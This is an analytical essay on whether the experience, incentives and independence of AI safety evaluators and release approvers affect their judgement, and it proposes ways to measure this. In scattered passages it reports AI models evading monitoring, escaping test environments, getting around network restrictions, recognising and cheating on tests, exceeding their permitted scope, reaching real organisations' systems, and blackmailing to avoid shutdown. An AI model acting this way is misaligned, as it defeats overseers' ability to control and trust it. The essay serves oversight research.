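The two models make different predictions about newcomers partly because they describe different situations. In one, a newcomer answers the same question as several colleagues and risks being the only one who is wrong. In the other, she has her own project, so there is nobody to copy. Devenow and Welch (1996) add that managers may "hide in the herd" to avoid assessment or "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

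The stubborn manager in Prendergast and Stole's model has also spent her time on a single project, so her stubbornness has more to do with familiarity than with experience. An evaluator with ten years' experience who moves to a new developer has no earlier estimates of its models to defend, so moving her could remove the stubbornness while keeping the experience.

### Stock analysts

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) tests for herding among analysts who forecast companies' profits. The job leaves a public record of what each analyst predicted and what the others predicted.

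Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for making bold forecasts (ones far from the consensus), even when the researchers accounted for accuracy. As one would expect given that risk, they stayed closer to the consensus than their senior colleagues did.

The veterans were bolder than the juniors, even though dismissing bold juniors should leave employers with cautious veterans. This makes it more likely that people grow bolder as the penalty for boldness shrinks. Alternatively, only the most talented of the bold juniors may have survived, and they stayed bold because they were usually right.

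The inexperienced analysts also revised their forecasts more often. That fits Prendergast and Stole's account of veterans who resist changing their minds, but experienced analysts might also have less to revise because their first forecasts were more accurate. The difference in boldness is evidence that experienced analysts are more willing to depart from the consensus, but their bold forecasts can still be wrong, and they may ignore the consensus only because they are harder to dismiss.

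AI evaluators have no published consensus to follow, but a developer's test results could serve as one. An outside evaluator who finds much more danger than the developer did will stand out, and a junior evaluator has less of a track record to cite when the developer disagrees. But qualified evaluators are scarcer than stock analysts, so their employers should be slower to dismiss them.

### Senior patent examiners

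Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that experienced American patent examiners granted more patents than new ones, and were more likely to grant them without first issuing a rejection. Experienced examiners also cited less prior art, the earlier inventions that can show an idea isn't new. These findings seem to conflict with the idea that experience gives people the confidence to say no, which would predict that examiners become stricter.

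Selection probably doesn't explain the result. Examiners who left for private law firms had been more lenient than those who stayed, so the remaining senior examiners should have been fairly strict.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman found a better explanation in the office's working rules. They followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets for an application, and examiners at the top of the scale get roughly half as long as beginners in the same field. After promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which is evidence against the idea that the examiners had simply learned to recognise good applications quickly.

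Having less time per application could hide an examiner's real gain in skill. Suppose a new examiner with 20 hours per application catches 60 of every 100 bad ones. After eight years she would catch 80 in the same time, but the office now gives her ten hours and she catches 50. In a study comparing her first year with her eighth, experience would appear to have made her worse. The first patent study is therefore weak evidence of how experience affects judgement when working conditions stay the same.

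Time may not be the only cause, because promotion also gives examiners more authority to sign off on decisions without a supervisor. Ideally, researchers would compare examiners who gained authority but kept the same hours with examiners who lost hours but gained no authority.

An American patent examiner has to justify a refusal, so if she runs out of time before finding an earlier invention, the applicant gets the patent. A lack of time can have the opposite effect where the applicant has to prove something. Missing evidence made Anthropic more cautious when it activated its ASL-3 protections, but it favours the launch when a developer treats a low test score as a reason to release.

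AI evaluators also seem to be losing time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If a developer gives its most trusted evaluators the most models and the least time for each, those evaluators could look lenient for the same reason as the senior patent examiners.

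### When practice produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about expert intuition and tried to settle when people can trust it. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions very fast. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for the same signs to keep meaning the same thing, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players have both, while people who pick shares or forecast distant political events have neither. Those people may still feel confident, so Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as a sign of skill.

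Factory auditing meets the first condition fairly well because the checklist hardly changes, and Short and colleagues found that less experienced teams reported fewer violations. In AI evaluation, people can learn much more from practice on some tasks than on others.

| Task | When the evaluator learns whether she was right | Whether old lessons still apply to new models | Likely value of experience |
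|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a model to give a dangerous answer | Usually the same day | Often | High |
| Breaking through a developer's monitoring | Within days | Until the developer changes its systems | High |
| Predicting what users will get a model to do | Weeks or months after release | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Telling whether a model behaves differently during a test | Rarely | Uncertain | Low so far |
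| Estimating the chance of a catastrophe | Possibly never | Unknown | Low |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how AI evaluators' accuracy changes with experience. If they are right, an evaluator could be excellent at finding weaknesses in a safeguard but no better than a thoughtful beginner at estimating how likely those weaknesses are to lead to disaster. Colleagues may trust her estimates because she is so good at finding weaknesses.

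An approver would learn little about catastrophes from a long run of safe releases. If each model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, she has a 78% chance of getting through 12 releases without any. If the chance is 0.2%, she has a 98% chance. A clean record is likely in both cases, although the first set of models is ten times as dangerous. She would learn even less from refusals, because nobody sees what the model would have done after release.

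The meaning of a test score also changes over time. Many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them, according to Axios. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at Cisco, says a score of 95% could mean that the developer has trained its model on the test. An evaluator who learned what a good score meant two years ago has to relearn it.

Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a cybersecurity test in which models must find serious flaws that nobody has published. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build the test responsibly. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and part of it would stop working whenever a software company fixed one of them.

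Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. An evaluator then has to work out how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. Experience with older models could mislead her, because good behaviour in a test was better evidence when models couldn't recognise tests.

AI evaluation therefore meets the first condition only partly, and the second mainly for the narrow technical tasks. Organisations could improve the feedback by asking evaluators to predict things that become known within weeks, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard. This would give evaluators practice, but their estimates of catastrophe would remain largely untested.

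### How warnings become normal

Experience can also teach people to ignore a danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor had come to accept the problem.

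Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design was not supposed to allow any. They analysed it, concluded that enough safety margin remained, and accepted the risk. Similar damage on the next flight then seemed normal, and slightly worse damage close to normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed NASA's rules and thought they were being careful.

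Long experience with the seals in the space shuttle's boosters reassured some people and frightened others. A burnt seal might have alarmed a newcomer, but people who had seen several come back from successful flights had a reason, though a bad one, to worry less. The engineers who objected the night before the Challenger launch also knew the seals very well. They worked for the company that made the boosters and wanted to wait for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, which favoured the people whose experience had reassured them.

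AI developers now see many small warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to get around safeguards, escape closed test environments or avoid monitoring, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 had tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, a team that runs 10,000 tests would see about 150 attempts. If all of them failed, the team might start to treat escape attempts as routine.

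This kind of drift is easier when a developer compares each model only with the last one. If the developer accepts any model whose escape rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's, a rate of 1.5% could reach 4.7% after 12 releases without anyone approving a large change. A fixed limit would prevent this, as long as the developer didn't raise it whenever a model exceeded it.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in contains evidence for and against normalisation. The responders who saw no need to stop the evaluation in June may have grown used to odd behaviour, or they may have made an ordinary mistake because they had never dealt with such an attack. OpenAI later paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests a serious failure can make people heed warnings again.

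The effect may not last. NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two years after *Challenger* and redesigned the joint. In 2003, it lost *Columbia* and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

AI developers may have so few experienced people that veterans' habits are not their main problem. David Robinson wrote in his resignation essay of 3 October 2026 that after three and a half years at OpenAI he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to the extract in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

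His remark is about time at one company, and a new colleague could have decades of experience elsewhere. It also doesn't prove that people leave OpenAI unusually fast. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of employees will have been there for at least three and a half years.

Departures have certainly contributed to the loss of experience at individual companies. Fortune (2024) listed eight that followed the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team working on how to control future AI systems. One was that of Collin Burns, who also worked at Anthropic. When someone moves between developers, the field keeps their experience even though one company loses it.

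Robinson had more practice with launches than almost anyone. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to NDTV Profit. But he came from law, journalism and technology policy, and joined OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning (Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* gives his full career). He had not previously managed safety for a dangerous technology, and he thinks his colleagues hadn't either. According to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI*, a Polish account of the essay, he observed that OpenAI lacks safety specialists from aviation and nuclear power.

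His main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems, then looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

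Besides working more with outside evaluators, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Those measures respond to the recent incidents but not to Robinson's point about whom OpenAI employs. The company could address that point by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in other high-risk industries. OpenAI is large enough that Robinson may not have met some of them.

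His resignation is weak evidence that experience makes people more willing to say no. He wrote reports on launches that others approved, and he left after a major break-in, which could have changed a newcomer's mind too. In September, while still employed, he wrote in a post about the changes at OpenAI, "I do not know whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint. A few weeks later he called its culture broken. He may have become more worried, or felt freer to speak after leaving.

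### What people from other industries would add

A nuclear engineer would immediately recognise some of OpenAI's failures. When a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions in September, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have, according to Globes' account of Robinson's essay (*בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*). Nuclear engineers have long experience with automatic shutdown systems and with testing them. They could ask who last tested the shutdown and what happens if nobody answers the alarm, even without understanding how a language model reasons.

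They would also ask whether several safeguards could fail together. Suppose a developer has three layers of monitoring and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If the layers fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 can evade every layer for the same reason, the system will miss about a thousand times as many. Safeguards failed together at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators.

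Their experience would be less useful against a system that adapts, because a model, unlike a pump, might behave better when it is being inspected. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* notes that Robinson himself describes models that do well in a safety test because they recognise it, then behave differently in real use. Specialists in computer security or fraud have more practice with opponents who respond to their checks. Robinson lists finance, along with aviation and nuclear power, as a field to learn from, and drawing on finance would bring in some of those specialists.

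Other industries also learned much of what they know through trial and error. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their aircraft. AI developers can adopt the resulting habits, such as reporting near misses, without repeating the accidents, but no record yet exists of how advanced models fail. Robinson accepts this. His second demand, quoted in Mint, is for "new science" to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

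Knowing older versions of a technology well does not guarantee good judgement about a new one. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers were experts, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They expected 6 megatons and got 15. An evaluator who has tested many earlier AI models could make the same kind of mistake about a new one.

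Newcomers from other industries could be more independent in one respect, because they can find work outside AI. A nuclear engineer dismissed by an AI developer could return to nuclear power, where few employers would care that she had clashed with an AI company. An evaluator who has worked only in AI has to look for her next job among the same few developers and testing groups. The engineer would still lose her unvested shares, and she might hesitate to challenge colleagues who know far more about models than she does. A developer could help by giving her clear authority over matters she understands, such as whether the shutdown system works, and pairing her with an experienced AI evaluator for the rest.

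## How the independence of AI approvers could be measured

No published study appears to link the decisions of AI evaluators or approvers to their pay, time in post or career. The closest research looks at organisations or whole bodies of published work.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers, funders, a regulator and an evaluator. In one version, the evaluator charged developers for each submission, let them keep their best score, and gave paying developers early information about how it would score new tests. In two runs of this version, with language models playing most of the organisations, published scores moved slightly further from what users got. These two runs and 30 simpler, rule-based ones gave different results on whether the arrangement made the market more concentrated, and neither result was firm. Dave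 and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it does not include individual evaluators with career incentives.

*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, about how they work. Interviews can reveal pressure but can't measure how much it changes findings. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition science in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to report favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. That ratio may partly reflect companies choosing to fund studies they expect to turn out well.

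### Too few releases

The obvious study would compare how often two groups of approvers delay a model, such as those with large shareholdings and those with none. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% statistical power), with the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, researchers would need about 82 decisions in each group, or 164 in total.

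Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 26 record-setting models from March 2023 to September 2026. At that rate, collecting 164 decisions would take about 22 years. If researchers split the 26 models into two equal groups, they would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, one group would have to delay about 72% of its models while the other delayed 20%.

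Developers also release models that set no records, and counting those releases would shorten the wait. But the same few people make most of the decisions, and ten decisions by one chief executive provide less information about approvers in general than one decision each by ten people. If each approver made five decisions, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, the number of decisions needed would rise by a factor of 1.8, to 148 per group, from about 30 approvers.

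Developers seldom publish refusals either. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. Even a complete list of refusals would not show which approvers were stricter, because a company might give its riskiest models to its most experienced approvers, who would then delay releases more often even if they applied the same standards as everyone else.

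### When a developer and an outsider report on the same model

Comparing two reports on the same model removes that last problem, since both sides are judging the same thing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a way to find such pairs by labeling each published test score by who reported it and flagging scores that only the developer has reported. Outsiders publish a lot about social harms. Of the 248 post-release sources that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted, 211 came entirely from third parties. Pairs on catastrophic risk are harder to find because an outsider usually needs the developer's private evidence to assess it.

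Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In a survey of 16 staff, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring.

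Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

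The other pair concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes largely by itself. Anthropic considered this risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report and found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect bad behaviour.

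| | Automated research | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk very low | Risk low but not negligible |
| METR's view | Agrees with the conclusion, but finds the evidence inadequate | Evidence generally clear, reasoning weak in places |
| Difference in access | METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages | METR saw the unredacted report |
| Difference in method | METR also used its own tests and months of public experience with the model | METR questioned the sensitivity of the alignment assessment |
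| Possible effect of incentives | Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk | None evident from the disagreement alone |

Much of the disagreement about automated research comes from differences in method and timing. METR finished its review in late April, after people had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could not have had that evidence in February.

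The follow-up messages are harder to explain by method alone. Checking only the worrying answers can only make the result less worrying, which is also the effect that pressure to find low risk would have. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on staff, and some people may well have misread the question. Anthropic could have tested for misreading by also messaging a few of the 11 who had answered "Unlikely". If misreading was common, some of them would probably have raised their estimates.

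METR had its own reasons to be careful, since Anthropic could veto publication of the automated research review. Anthropic removed nothing. METR still criticised Anthropic's main evidence, so the veto power evidently didn't silence it, but outsiders can't tell whether it led METR to soften the wording.

Different test methods can also produce a large gap between scores, even when nobody's incentives have changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests how well models solve unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. If OpenAI had published the higher score and an outsider had published the lower one, many readers would have suspected bias.

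Sometimes the developer's result is the more alarming one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that models would blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that they got this result by repeatedly closing off the models' other options. That July, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many experiments of this general kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, though it accepted that its criticisms did not apply to every paper. We would not expect this dispute if developers always played down danger. The institute's researchers now state their hypotheses before running an experiment, which makes it harder to choose an interpretation afterwards, whatever the motive.

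### Backchecks

Cases where two teams happen to evaluate the same model are too few and too varied to measure bias. A planned study would apply Gujarat's backchecks to a random sample of AI evaluations, with a second team repeating each one without seeing the first team's results. Honest teams can disagree about a model, but their errors should fall in both directions, so the direction of disagreements matters more than the number. If evaluators who depend on a developer's invitations nearly always find less risk than the second team, while other evaluators find more risk as often as less, dependence is a likely cause.

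One of OpenAI's own results would be a good candidate for replication by a second team. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI acknowledges that its models' awareness of being tested limits what such results show. The second team could write its own tasks and check whether Astra's rate is still 0%. Even if the model were unaware of being tested, no failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

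Backchecks on a random sample can detect habitual leniency, but they are poor at catching rare failures, which call for a search of the full records. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them.

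The second team in a backcheck needs the version of the model that the first team tested, because the developer could otherwise quietly fix the model first. It also needs the first team's notes, so both the developer and the first team must consent. The field is small, and the second team may hesitate to contradict people it knows. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help by using its power to request an outside review, but it had not done so for the company's August 2026 Risk Report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

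### Planted flaws

With a backcheck, nobody knows for certain which team is right. Researchers could avoid this by planting flaws themselves, for example by disabling part of a monitoring system in a sealed-off copy. Suppose they plant 20 flaws, and two evaluators' working notes show that each found 16. One evaluator reports 15 of them and the other reports nine. They are equally skilled at finding flaws, but the second leaves out seven she knows about, while the first leaves out one. Counting only the reported flaws would have made the second evaluator look less competent.

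Researchers could run a similar test on approvers by giving them all the same file of evidence about an invented model and telling half of them that the company had already announced a launch date. If that half gave lower risk estimates, the date must have influenced them, because it is not evidence about the model's safety. Estimates on a scale also require fewer people than yes-or-no decisions. Researchers would need about 22 people per group to detect a gap as large as the biggest one between the forensic experts hired by opposite sides, and about 87 per group to detect a gap half that size.

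*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests questions that could accompany such a file. People deciding about a fictional company are asked how a broader or narrower framing would change their decision, and what they must have misjudged if it proves unsafe six months later. They are also asked to imagine being a saboteur who wants the company to make a bad decision. The answers would show whether an approver understands the evidence, but someone who answers well in an exercise may still lack the courage to object to a real launch.

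People behave better when they know someone is testing them, so evaluators would have to agree in advance to being tested with planted flaws, without knowing when to expect them. The developer would have to agree too, and could ruin the test by choosing easy flaws or leaking the answers. An outside body should therefore choose the flaws, keep the answers secret and make sure that nothing planted reaches a live system. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would be well placed to do this.

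### Random assignment

If a developer always invites evaluators it trusts, researchers can't separate the effect of that trust from the reasons for it. Choosing qualified evaluators at random would solve this, especially if each evaluator examined several developers' models.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used such a crossed design with AI models as the judges. Four models each judged whether answers from all four were appropriate. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. General leniency explains part of this 16-point gap, since GPT-5.5 also approved about 5 points more of the other models' answers than the other judges did. The remaining 11 points or so may reflect favouritism, but that figure is a rough estimate because there were only 50 answers from each model.

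The patent study separated favouritism from general leniency in much the same way. The method would also work for a former OpenAI employee who now tests several developers' models.

If evaluators were assigned by lot, developers would have to give up choosing them, though they could regain some control by objecting to particular people on security grounds. Researchers can limit the effect of these objections by recording each one and comparing results by the evaluator originally drawn, even if someone else did the work. A government pilot may be the easiest place to start. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut law of May 2026 under which the state can select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards. If several of them were qualified for the same job, the state could choose among them by lot.

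### Sealed recommendations

In the cheapest design, which needs no outside evaluator, each adviser would give a written risk estimate and recommendation to someone who can't alter them before executives comment on a launch. After the discussion, she would record both again. An adviser whose estimate fell from 2% to 0.5% after the chief executive spoke would have to explain what new evidence she had heard.

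Even a few decisions could be informative. If discussion only helped advisers correct their mistakes, their risk estimates should rise about as often as they fall. Suppose ten advisers, each on a different launch, change their estimates, and nine lower them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. Researchers would first have to exclude changes that followed a new safeguard or test, since those can be good reasons to lower an estimate.

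Only the developer and its advisers would have to consent, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could try sealed estimates with its next model. A chief executive could still influence the estimates by mentioning the launch date before they are sealed, and advisers who know what their leaders want may soften even their first estimates. Comparing the sealed estimates with those of an outside team would reveal some of this influence. Company lawyers may also dislike creating a written record that a court could later demand.

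### A minimum decision record

Any of these designs would be easier to carry out if developers published a short record of each decision, including decisions to delay or refuse a release. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for outside audits that covers the auditors' experience, access and financial interests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". The developers' record could be equally brief, with one entry for each person who advised on the decision or made it.

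| Item | What to publish | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whether the person tests, advises or decides | Adviser |
| Time in post | Time in this post and, separately, at the company | 8 months; 5 years |
| Financial interest | Value of shares within a broad range, and the proportion unvested | $1 million to $5 million; half unvested |
| Recommendation | Sealed estimate and advice, final estimate and advice, and the reason for any change | 2%, hold back; later 0.5%, release, after a new safeguard |
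| Final decision | Who decided, when, and on what conditions | Chief executive; released three weeks late with the new safeguard |

The entries don't need names, but colleagues could still easily identify one adviser among five. Giving shareholdings in broad ranges and publishing the record a year or two after the decision would make this harder. The developer could give a trusted researcher the full version sooner.

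The record should also list every outside evaluation that the developer commissioned, published or not. If five honest teams estimate a model's risk and the developer publishes only the mildest report, the published estimate will typically be more than one standard deviation below the average of such estimates. Readers might then blame the evaluators for a bias that came entirely from the developer's choice of report.

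Someone also has to check that the record is accurate. This reviewer should compare the published entries with the sealed originals before relying on interviews, because employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025).
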